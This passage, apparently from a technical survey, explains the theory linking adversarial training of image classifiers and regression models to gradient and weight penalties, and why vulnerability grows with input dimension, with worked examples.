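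Unlike the adversarial penalty, which acts on the loss, Bishop's penalty acts on the network's outputs. But Finlay and Oberman cite him for the claim that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. His result for the cross-entropy loss supports this claim under the earlier calibration condition, that labels occur with the probabilities the network predicts. With one output y, his penalty is the squared derivative of y divided by y(1−y), which under this condition equals the average squared loss gradient. Noise of variance η² then adds (η²/2)‖g‖₂² to the loss on average, the same form as the term from an attacker penalised quadratically for perturbation size. In the three-pixel example, where the squared gradient norm is 0.1025, random changes of 0.1 per pixel would add about 0.0005 to the loss, roughly a ninetieth of the 0.045 from FGSM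 changes of the same size.

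## Theorems on when robust training equals a penalty

For a linear model, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, which shows where the gradient penalty is correct and where it is not. For nonlinear models, the available theorems describe only the limit as the budget ε goes to zero.

### The worst case for a linear model

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, computes the score w · x + b and predicts the class from its sign. The margin m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ). By the definition of the dual norm, an attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖\*. If the loss ℓ(m) never rises as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is therefore

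ℓ(m − ε‖w‖\*)

The same perturbation is worst for every such loss, because the attacker only has to lower the margin as far as possible.

In linear regression, the residual r is the difference between the true value and the prediction. An attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖\* in either direction and will choose the direction that increases |r|, so the worst-case squared error is (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) is based on this formula. It also proves a general version for any loss that is a convex function of the score. The maximum loss over the perturbation ball occurs at the highest or lowest score the attacker can reach, so it is enough to compare the loss at those two scores.

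### Finding the worst perturbation and predicting the loss

In logistic regression, a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation, but the loss does not then rise by exactly ε‖g‖\*. The two properties are easy to confuse, but the first does not imply the second.

Logistic regression at margin m has loss log(1 + e^(−m)) and input gradient −yw/(1 + e^m). The gradient's entries have the same signs as those of −yw, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for any ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the margin is 2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 1. The clean loss is 0.127, and the attack lowers the margin to 1, where the loss is 0.313. The gradient penalty uses the slope of the loss at margin 2, which has magnitude 0.119, so the penalised loss is 0.246. The penalised loss therefore leaves out more than a third of the true increase. If ε‖w‖₁ is only 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.1394 and the penalised loss is 0.1388, a gap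 of about 0.0005.

The penalised loss is too low in both cases because it follows the tangent to the loss curve, and a convex curve never falls below its tangent. For a linear model with a convex loss, the penalised loss can therefore be lower than the worst-case loss but never higher.

The table compares four common losses, where c = ε‖w‖\*. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

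| Loss | Worst-case loss | Loss plus ε‖g‖\* | When the two are equal (c > 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute error, \|r\| | \|r\| + c | \|r\| + c | r is not 0 |
| Squared error, r² | r² + 2c\|r\| + c² | r² + 2c\|r\| | never |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m + c) | 1 − m + c if m < 1, and 0 if m > 1 | m < 1, or m ≥ 1 + c |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m+c)) | log(1 + e^(−m)) + c/(1 + e^m) | never |

The first claim can fail too, even for a linear model, if the loss is flat at the data point. With the hinge loss, a margin of 1.5 and c = 1, the input gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, but the worst-case loss is 0.5. The same happens with squared error when the residual is zero.

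### When the second-order term decides the solution

Zero residuals are common in linear regression with more weights than training examples, because many different weight vectors fit every example exactly. The squared error and the gradient penalty are both zero for these vectors, so they all minimise the penalised objective. Their FGSM training loss is also zero, because FGSM does not perturb an input whose gradient is zero.

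The exact worst-case loss for such a fit is ε²‖w‖\*², which is smallest for the weight vector with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when the training inputs are linearly independent, this minimum-norm fit minimises the full worst-case objective if and only if ε is at or below a data-dependent threshold.

The simplest example has one training input of ℓ2 length 1, a target value of 1 and an ℓ2 attacker. The threshold for the attacker's budget is 1. Below it, the model fits the example exactly, and above it, the best weights are all zero. Standard penalties on the weights act more gradually. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights to the squared error, and the lasso adds a multiple of their ℓ1 norm. Both approach an exact fit only as that multiple goes to zero.

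### Penalties inside and outside the loss

Weight decay is the general name for adding a norm of the weights to the training loss. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, worst-case training of a logistic regression minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

whereas ℓ1 weight decay minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) compare these two objectives in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. With weight decay, increasing ‖w‖₁ at fixed margins raises the objective at a rate of λ per unit for every example. With the norm inside the loss, the rate depends on the example's margin. When ε‖w‖₁ is 1, it is 0.27ε per unit at margin 2, 0.007ε at margin 6 and 0.993ε at margin −4. The two objectives are alike only for examples that the model gets badly wrong under attack, where the logistic loss is nearly linear.

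Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because the penalty can disappear once the model makes confident predictions. Galloway and colleagues object that it disappears only for predictions that are both confident and correct, which a large ε rules out. Their argument is clearest when the margin is written as ‖w‖\* · d, where d is the distance from the input to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm, counted as negative for misclassified inputs. The worst-case margin is then

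‖w‖\* · (d − ε)

The attack moves every example a distance ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, while weight decay limits the scale factor ‖w‖\*. If the signed distance d from the boundary exceeds ε for every training example, scaling up the weights drives the worst-case loss to zero, and the penalty vanishes as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. If d is below ε for some examples, scaling up the weights makes the loss on those examples grow without limit.

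Galloway and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that separates the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. The model trained with FGSM at ε = 0.25 reached about 96% accuracy on clean images and 71% under FGSM with the same budget. A model with ℓ2 weight decay was equally accurate on clean images but reached only 41% under FGSM. But it did much better than the FGSM-trained model against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, which follows only if resistance to several kinds of attack matters more than resistance to the ℓ∞ attack the training targeted. Their best result under FGSM, 75%, came from very strong ℓ1 weight decay, which penalises the same norm that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits.

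*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that weight decay in support vector machines also corresponds exactly to a worst case, but for an attacker with one budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data, the worst-case total hinge loss is the clean total plus c‖w‖\*. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the attacker cannot raise the total by more than c‖w‖\*. Using the whole budget on one misclassified example raises it by exactly that much, and every linear classifier misclassifies at least one example when the classes are not separable. In adversarial training, by contrast, each of the n examples has its own budget ε, so the perturbations can add up to nε.

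*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) examines when robust linear regression is equivalent to adding a penalty. When each example has its own budget, the worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus a fixed multiple of ‖w‖\* if the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual. For least squares, which the paper writes as the square root of the summed squares, such a penalty gives only an upper bound. The paper also shows that when the robust and penalized objectives are not equivalent, they may have no solution in common, whatever the weight of the penalty.

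The solutions can still coincide on some datasets. The worst-case squared error contains the cross term 2ε|r|‖w‖\*, which normally depends on how well the model fits. Ribeiro and colleagues consider centred inputs, positive targets and weights small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The average residual then equals the average target whatever the weights are, so the cross term becomes a fixed multiple of ‖w‖\*. Under these conditions, a solution of ℓ∞ adversarial training also solves the lasso for some penalty weight. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, the two methods gave almost the same coefficients across a range of penalty strengths.

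### An attacker who moves the whole data distribution

Deep networks have no such closed formula, but general theorems apply when the attacker's budget is small. Many come from Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, in which the attacker replaces the whole training distribution with a nearby one.

The training set can be viewed as a distribution that gives each example equal probability. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. For order k, it is the kth root of the average kth power of the distance moved. For order ∞, it is the largest distance moved. An attacker limited to an order-∞ distance of ε can therefore move each example by at most ε, as in ordinary adversarial training. With a finite order, the attacker can move some examples further by moving others less.

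Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove the main limit theorem in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at example i, then

worst-case average loss = average loss + ε · (average of ‖gᵢ‖\*^s)^(1/s) + o(ε), where 1/k + 1/s = 1

Here o(ε) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε goes to zero. The model stays fixed while the training set grows and the budget shrinks, and the result holds with probability 1 over the random draw of the data. For orders k above 1, the theorem assumes that the gradient changes by at most h · t^κ between two points a distance t apart, where κ lies between 0 and 1 and k is at least 1 + κ. The factor h may vary from point to point, but a certain power of it must have a finite average. For order 1, the theorem assumes that the slope of the loss is bounded and that the data have a continuous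 density. The basic theorem lets the attacker change the labels as well as the inputs, but similar results hold when the labels are fixed.

The form of the penalty depends on how the attacker divides the budget among examples. To first order, moving example i by a distance tᵢ raises its loss by ‖gᵢ‖\* · tᵢ. With order ∞, the best choice is tᵢ = ε for every example, and the average gain is ε times the average dual norm. With order 2, the budget caps only the average of tᵢ², at ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice is then to make tᵢ proportional to ‖gᵢ‖\*, and the average gain is ε times the root mean square of the dual norms.

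For example, suppose two training examples have gradient norms of 1 and 3, and ε is 0.1. The order-∞ attacker moves both by 0.1, for an average gain of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The order-2 attacker moves them by about 0.045 and 0.134, for an average gain of 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.224.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2021) note in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* that the order-∞ attacker is the weakest of the family for a given ε. They add that its penalty is a plain average over examples, which suits training on small batches. The root mean square does not split into one term per example.

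For linear models, Gao and colleagues also prove an exact result for order 1 that holds at any ε. For the logistic and hinge losses, the worst-case average loss is the clean average plus ε‖w‖\*, which is again weight decay. The order-1 attacker can move a tiny share of the probability very far, to where the loss has its full slope of 1. If the earlier logistic example, with margin 2 and ε‖w‖\* = 1, were the whole training set, the order-1 worst-case loss would be 1.127, compared with 0.313 for an attacker who must stay within ε of the example.

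### Attackers who choose partly at random

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, study an attacker between the worst case and random noise. This attacker draws the perturbation at random from the ball and pays a price for departing from the uniform distribution. In one version, the loss at x is replaced by

τ · log(average over the ball of e^(L(x + δ)/τ))

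where τ sets the price. For small τ this is close to the maximum loss in the ball, and for large τ it is close to the average.

As ε and τ both go to zero, the penalty depends on their ratio. If ε/τ grows without limit, the penalty is the usual ε‖g‖\*. If ε/τ goes to zero, the penalty is ε²/(2τ) times the variance of g · v, where v is a random point in the unit ball. If ε/τ approaches a positive constant, the penalty lies between these two forms.

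The variance penalty need not involve the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ ball, each entry of v is uniform on [−1, 1], with variance 1/3, so the penalty is ε²‖g‖₂²/(6τ). An ℓ∞ attacker who chooses almost at random therefore produces a squared ℓ2 penalty, as Gaussian noise does under the calibration condition described earlier. In the earlier example with g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the usual ℓ1 penalty was 0.045. The earlier formula for a linear loss gives a penalty of 0.036 at τ = 0.001 and 0.0017 at τ = 0.1.

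### Budgets that shrink as the dataset grows

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove the average-dual-norm limit directly for ordinary adversarial training. They assume that the gradient is uniformly continuous and that its dual norm has a finite average. They then apply the result to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the penalty in these models is

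ε‖w‖₁ · (average absolute slope of the loss with respect to the score)

The second factor separates this penalty from ℓ1 weight decay, and it shrinks as a logistic model becomes more confident in correct predictions.

Their main theorem describes the trained weights as the number of examples n grows and the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n^γ. It assumes a fixed number of weights, a convex loss and some regularity conditions.

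- If γ is above 1/2, the penalty fades so quickly that the weights behave in the limit as they would after ordinary training.
- If γ is exactly 1/2, the penalty and the sampling noise are of the same size. A weight whose true value is zero then has a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero in the limit.
- If γ is between 0 and 1/2, the bias from the penalty outweighs the sampling noise, and the weights approach their true values more slowly.

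Xie and Huo find that only γ = 1/2 recovers zeros in this way, and that ℓp attackers with p strictly between 1 and ∞ do not produce the effect. With γ = 1/2, quadrupling the data halves the budget. The theorem does not cover a constant budget, but image classification experiments usually fix the budget at a value such as 8/255, regardless of the number of images.

### What the limit leaves open at a fixed budget

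A limit theorem guarantees that the first-order approximation reaches any desired relative accuracy when the budget is small enough, but it does not establish whether 8/255 is small enough for a given network.

Suppose the loss rises by t + ½Kt² when the input moves a distance t in the worst direction. The gradient penalty at ε = 8/255 is 0.031 for any K. If K is 1, the second-order term adds only 0.0005, but if K is 200, it adds 0.098, about three times the penalty. Both losses satisfy the smoothness conditions of the theorems.

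García Trillos and García Trillos give a sharper result for orders from 2 to ∞. If one constant bounds the second derivatives of the loss for all permitted weights, the remainder is of order ε² uniformly over those weights. For ordinary adversarial training, Taylor's theorem gives a remainder of at most ½Cε², where C bounds how fast the gradient changes. In logistic regression with an ℓ∞ budget, C is ‖w‖₁²/4. In the example with ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the bound is therefore 0.125, and the actual gap was 0.067. But C grows with the square of the weights, so a budget that was small enough early in training may be too large later. For a deep network, a useful value of C is much harder to obtain.

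The sharper theorem also implies that a minimiser of either objective brings the other to within order ε² of its minimum. The two minimisers can still have very different weights, as in the regression with more weights than examples.

ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness conditions because their input gradients are discontinuous. The limit still holds for a fixed network and a finite training set if no example lies exactly on a discontinuity, since the loss is then differentiable at every example. But the discontinuity nearest to an example may be well inside the ball of radius 8/255 around it.

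These theorems also assume a fixed network and guarantee a good approximation only when the budget is small enough for that network. In practice, the developer sets the budget first, and training then changes the weights to lower the loss at that budget. The theorems don't rule out that training reaches weights for which the chosen budget is too large for the approximation to be good.

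## Theory that vulnerability grows with input dimension

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the gradient penalty is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, a sum with one term for every pixel value. Larger images have more terms, so the sum grows unless the individual terms shrink fast enough to compensate.

### From d to √d

Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument using a linear model with output w · x. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift this output by up to ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmd if the d weights have average magnitude m. For fixed m, the shift grows in proportion to d, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. In an image with many pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

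Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that weights typically get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation gives the weights into a neuron a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, to keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. A neuron with d inputs then has weights of typical size 1/√d, so the shift grows like d/√d = √d.

The table gives the shift for a single linear neuron when ε is 0.01 and pixel values are scaled to a mean square of 1. For the smallest image, the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d. The last three columns differ in how the weights shrink as the image gets larger.

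| Image (three colours) | d | Weights keep their size | Weights shrink like 1/√d | Weights shrink like 1/d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 7.08 | 1.77 | 0.44 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 28.3 | 3.54 | 0.44 |

With the standard 1/√d scaling, the output on an unaltered image is typically about 1 in size at every resolution. The attack shifts the output by less than that at 32 × 32 and by more than three times that at 256 × 256. Random changes of ±0.01 per value would typically shift the output by only 0.01 at any resolution.

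If the random weights keep their size instead, the output on unaltered images doubles from one row to the next, and the attack's effect relative to that output again grows like √d. The correction therefore changes the predicted shift, and with it the predicted loss, more than it changes the prediction of whether the decision flips.

The last column describes a classifier whose vulnerability does not grow with input dimension. Suppose an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear classifier can divide each old weight equally among the copies, which leaves its output and ‖w‖₁ unchanged. Its weights then shrink like 1/d, whereas standard initialisation makes them shrink only like 1/√d.

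### Counting paths through a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the calculation from one neuron to deep ReLU networks under five assumptions:

- H1: a ReLU follows every neuron outside the input layer and blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- H2: the neurons form layers, and a path from input to output crosses each layer at most once.
- H3: every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron. Practitioners call this He initialisation.
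- H4: weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: two different weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.

H3 to H5 hold by design in a freshly initialised network. H1 is an approximation, because the weights partly determine which ReLUs are open.

The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path on which every ReLU is open contributes the product of its weights. This sum is zero on average, so the proof uses its average square. The cross terms between paths average to zero because the paths use different, uncorrelated weights, which leaves one squared term per path. Each neuron on the path multiplies this term by 1/n, where n is the neuron's number of inputs. This factor is the average squared weight, 2/n, times the 1/2 chance that the neuron's ReLU is open.

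For example, suppose a network has four inputs (d = 4), three hidden neurons and one output. Each path from an input to the output picks up factors of 1/4 at the hidden neuron and 1/3 at the output, and their product is 1/12. Each input has three paths, so its squared derivative averages 3/12 = 1/4, or 1/d.

A random walk shows why this works for any arrangement of layers. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of following a particular path is the same product of 1/n factors. Since the walk must end at some input, the path probabilities add up to 1, and so do the average squared derivatives with respect to the inputs.

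Each input contributes equally to this total if the paths from every input pass through neurons with the same collection of input counts. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do, except at the image border. Under this condition, each squared derivative averages 1/d, regardless of the network's depth, width or layout.

To get from scores to the loss, the proof writes the input gradient g as a weighted sum of the score gradients. If y is the predicted probability of the true class, the squared entries of g average

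[(1 − y)² + the sum of the other squared probabilities] / d

An untrained ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has 0.9 in the brackets. A network that gives 0.99 to the true class and 0.01 to one other has 0.0002, and its input gradient is about 67 times smaller. At a fixed level of confidence, however, the entries still have typical size 1/√d, and hence

‖g‖q grows like d^(1/q − 1/2)

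Theorem 4 of the paper states this for fully connected networks, and Theorem 5 for any feedforward ReLU network that meets the assumptions and the symmetry condition. Corollary 6 applies it to stacks of convolutional and dense layers, including strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the image. Without the symmetry condition, Theorem 5 still shows that the ℓ2 norm of each score's gradient does not depend on d.

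### Matching budgets across norms and image sizes

For an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget, the predicted rise in loss, ε‖g‖₁, grows like √d. To extend this to other norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the budget for an ℓp attack at

ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p)

where ε_∞ is the same for all image sizes. This is the ℓp norm of a perturbation that changes every value by ε_∞. The product ε_p‖g‖q then grows like d^(1/p + 1/q − 1/2), which is √d for every p because 1/p + 1/q = 1.

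| Attack norm | Growth of the dual norm of g | Growth of the matched budget | Predicted rise, matched budget | Predicted rise, fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | √d | constant | √d | √d |
| ℓ2 | constant | √d | √d | constant |
| ℓ1 | 1/√d | d | √d | 1/√d |

The ℓ1 row leaves out a slowly growing logarithmic factor, since the largest of many random entries exceeds the typical one.

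For ℓ2 attacks, all of the growth comes from increasing the budget with image size. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the predicted rise is the same for all image sizes. The case for matching is that a fixed ℓ2 budget allows only fainter changes as images get larger. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 lets an attacker change every value of a 32 × 32 image by 8/255, but every value of a 256 × 256 image by only 1/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also justify the rule by the ratio ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂, the strength of the image relative to that of the perturbation. Natural images have similar statistics at different resolutions, so ‖x‖₂ grows like √d, and holding the ratio fixed lets the ℓ2 budget grow at the same rate. They also apply this argument to p = 1, but it fails there because an ℓ1 attacker can put the whole budget into one pixel value. A fixed ratio then lets the ℓ1 budget grow only like √d, and the predicted rise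 stays constant. The rule gives an ℓ1 budget of 96 for CIFAR-10 when ε_∞ is 8/255, and the optimal first-order attack would add all of it to a single value that can only range from 0 to 1. The claim of √d growth is therefore solid for ℓ∞ attacks, reasonable for ℓ2 and weak for ℓ1.

### Pooling, skip connections and the scale of the weights

The proofs apply to networks at initialisation. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, which violates the assumptions, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rely on experiments to argue that the scaling still holds after training. The theorems also do not cover residual networks, because their skip connections have a fixed weight of 1, which violates H3.

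Average pooling replaces each group of *a* neurons with their mean, so each input gets a fixed weight of 1/*a*, much smaller than the typical random weight of about 1/√*a*. A further theorem in the paper shows that each such layer divides the gradients of the scores by √*a*. Three layers of 2 × 2 pooling therefore shrink them eightfold. If pooling alone reduces the image to a single position, vulnerability no longer grows with *d*. On CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling resisted attacks better than networks with strided convolutions or max pooling, but their gradients were about ten times larger than the theorem predicts.

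Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive constant only rescales its scores, which changes the input gradient of the loss but not the decisions. A large ‖g‖₁ therefore does not imply that a small perturbation can flip a decision. For a two-class network with score f(x), the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ is a better guide because rescaling the weights does not change it. If f is close to linear around x, this ratio approximates the ℓ2 distance to the nearest input with a different decision.

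### A single gradient step in a random network

Later theorems estimate that distance and prove that a single gradient step covers it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer, random weights and an input of ℓ2 length √d. They show that with high probability:

- the score f(x) has a size of order 1,
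- its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of order 1,
- for smooth activation functions, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, when the input moves a distance of 1.

The gradient therefore hardly changes over the distance needed to bring the score to zero, and one step along it flips the score's sign. For a ReLU network in this set-up, that distance is typically about 1. A CIFAR-10-sized input has length 55, so the perturbation is less than 2% of the input's length, and this percentage falls like 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. With ReLUs, the attacker can use one fixed direction for all inputs.

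The proof for ReLU networks requires the number of hidden neurons to be larger than the input dimension d by a factor of about log² d, but smaller than an exponential function of a small power of d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of activation functions, with a perturbation whose size relative to the input goes to zero as the input dimension and the width grow.

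*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed depth. The relative perturbation is again at most a constant times 1/√d, and the scale of the weights does not matter. But the proof requires the narrowest layer to be at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) wide, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1, one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, this is more than 10^200. The theorem therefore describes a limit and gives no usable figure for networks of practical size. The paper also shows that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of d can be nearly constant, which rules out adversarial examples. Path counting has no such restriction on depth, because it gives only the average squared gradient and does not establish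 whether a perturbation flips the decision.

These theorems guarantee near-linearity only at distances much smaller than √d. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball with fixed budget ε lie at distance ε√d, a fixed fraction of the input's length. A random network can therefore have an adversarial example well inside the ball, found by one gradient step, even though the theorems do not guarantee that the first-order approximation holds in the rest of the ball.

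### Bounds that apply to every classifier

Other researchers derived vulnerability from the data. Their proofs use concentration of measure, which means that nearly all points in a high-dimensional distribution tend to lie close to any set of substantial size. On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, for example, all but about one part in seven million of the sphere lies within 0.1 of any half of it. If a classifier assigns half the sphere to another class, almost every point has an adversarial example within 0.1.

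*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a synthetic task with two classes, spread evenly over spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. It proves that for any classifier with a fixed error rate, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. With a 1% error rate and 500 dimensions, this average can be at most about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

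A ReLU network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and this task allows a perfect classifier. One network that Gilmer and colleagues tried, which used squared activations, learned a perfect decision boundary from unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The method links points closer than a threshold, chosen so that points on the inner sphere link to each other and points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small perturbation does not change this pattern.

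Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They consider images whose values lie between 0 and 1 and a classifier that assigns at most half of all possible images to class c. If U is the highest probability density of class c, a random image from this class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

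1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π. If the images were pure noise, U would be 1, and the bound would be 99.3% at ε = 1 for any number of pixels. The largest possible distance between two images is √d, so this perturbation becomes smaller relative to that distance as d grows.

The bound is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. For example, if a classifier only checks whether the first pixel value is above 0.5, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip its decision only when that value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is the case for about 6% of noise images. Adding more pixels does not help the attacker. Concentration of measure alone therefore cannot explain why ℓ∞ vulnerability should grow with image size.

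### Whether real images satisfy the assumptions

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that image classes do not resemble noise. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the correlation increases with resolution, so the probability becomes increasingly concentrated in a small part of the space. Higher resolution also gives a classifier more information, which should help it. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from the classifiers.

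The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST images by copying each pixel into a b × b block does not change the best achievable robustness if the ℓ2 budget grows by a factor of b. This is the matched budget from above, since d grows by b². They attributed the greater vulnerability of ordinary classifiers on enlarged images to weak training. As evidence that the data still matter, they compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, whose images have almost as many values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads the classes out and lowers U.

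Gilmer and colleagues also had doubts about real data. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow much more robustness at that error rate than the network had.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that if some classifier resists ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on most inputs, at least one class must have most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. This requirement is less severe than it sounds, because in high dimensions a slightly smaller radius gives a far smaller volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has less than 10^−140 of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Small volume alone does not guarantee a robust classifier,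 since two tiny classes could lie side by side, but one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

The volume condition can be tested on photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around the images of each class in three datasets and wrote its volume as e^(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ = 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes informative only when the perturbation changes pixel values by about 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. The estimate of λ is rough because a box around a finite sample can be much smaller than the true range of a class. The researchers also started with only a few hundred or thousand images per class and produced at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and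 filtering them. But the margin is wide enough that the bound is unlikely to explain attacks on real photographs. The researchers did not measure the separation between classes, and they leave open whether geometry or network architecture causes the vulnerability.

### Copied pixels as a test

Gilmer and colleagues' bound and the theorems on random networks both give relative ℓ2 perturbations that shrink like 1/√d, so vulnerability that grows like √d does not favour either explanation. Enlarging images by copying pixels separates the two. This leaves the best possible robustness at matched budgets unchanged, so any increase in vulnerability must come from the network or its training.

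A theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, suggests how the increase could persist after training. They consider images that lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, as images with copied pixels do. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by a combination of training images, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial values. Melamed and colleagues prove that the trained network's gradient in these perpendicular directions stays large and nearly constant over distances much smaller than √d. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 by copying pixels leaves 98% of the input dimensions perpendicular to all the images.

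The theorem applies to a fully connected network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and a fixed output layer. Weight decay would shrink the untrained components. Single-step adversarial training can also change them, because the gradient can have different signs at copies of the same pixel, and the perturbed images then leave the subspace. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The theorem does not cover these networks, but the ℓ1 norm of their input gradient still grew like √d after ordinary training.

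## Why the first-order argument fails for larger perturbations

The error of the first-order approximation also depends on input dimension. For an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget, the gradient penalty grows like √d in the theory above, while the standard bound on the error grows like d. That bound also grows with the square of the budget, so an approximation that works well at 1/255 may fail at 8/255.

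### The size of the omitted term

Suppose that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance t changes the input gradient by at most βt in ℓ2 norm. The constant β then limits the curvature of the loss. On the straight path from x to x + δ, the gradient a fraction s of the way along differs from g by at most βs‖δ‖₂. The slope along the path therefore differs from g · δ by at most βs‖δ‖₂². Averaging over s from 0 to 1 replaces s with ½, which gives

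|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| ≤ β‖δ‖₂²/2

The points of an ℓ∞ ball farthest from its centre are the corners, where ‖δ‖₂² = dε². FGSM moves to a corner whenever no entry of g is zero. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the bound takes these values:

| Budget ε | dε² | Largest possible error | Gradient penalty relative to 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 0.047 | 0.024β | 1 |
| 2/255 | 0.19 | 0.094β | 2 |
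| 4/255 | 0.76 | 0.38β | 4 |
| 8/255 | 3.0 | 1.5β | 8 |

Increasing ε from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplies the penalty by 8 and the possible error by 64. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, dε² at ε = 8/255 is about 148.

The true error can come close to this bound. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear regression whose training inputs all lie along one axis. Gradient descent leaves the weights for the other axes at their random initial values. As in the earlier regression with perfect fits, the input gradient is zero at every data point, so any rise in loss under attack comes from the omitted term. If the loss is half the squared error and the unused weights have standard deviation 1/√d, then β is about 1. An attacker who changes every unused coordinate by 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96, compared with a bound of 1.5. At 1/255, the rise is about 0.015.

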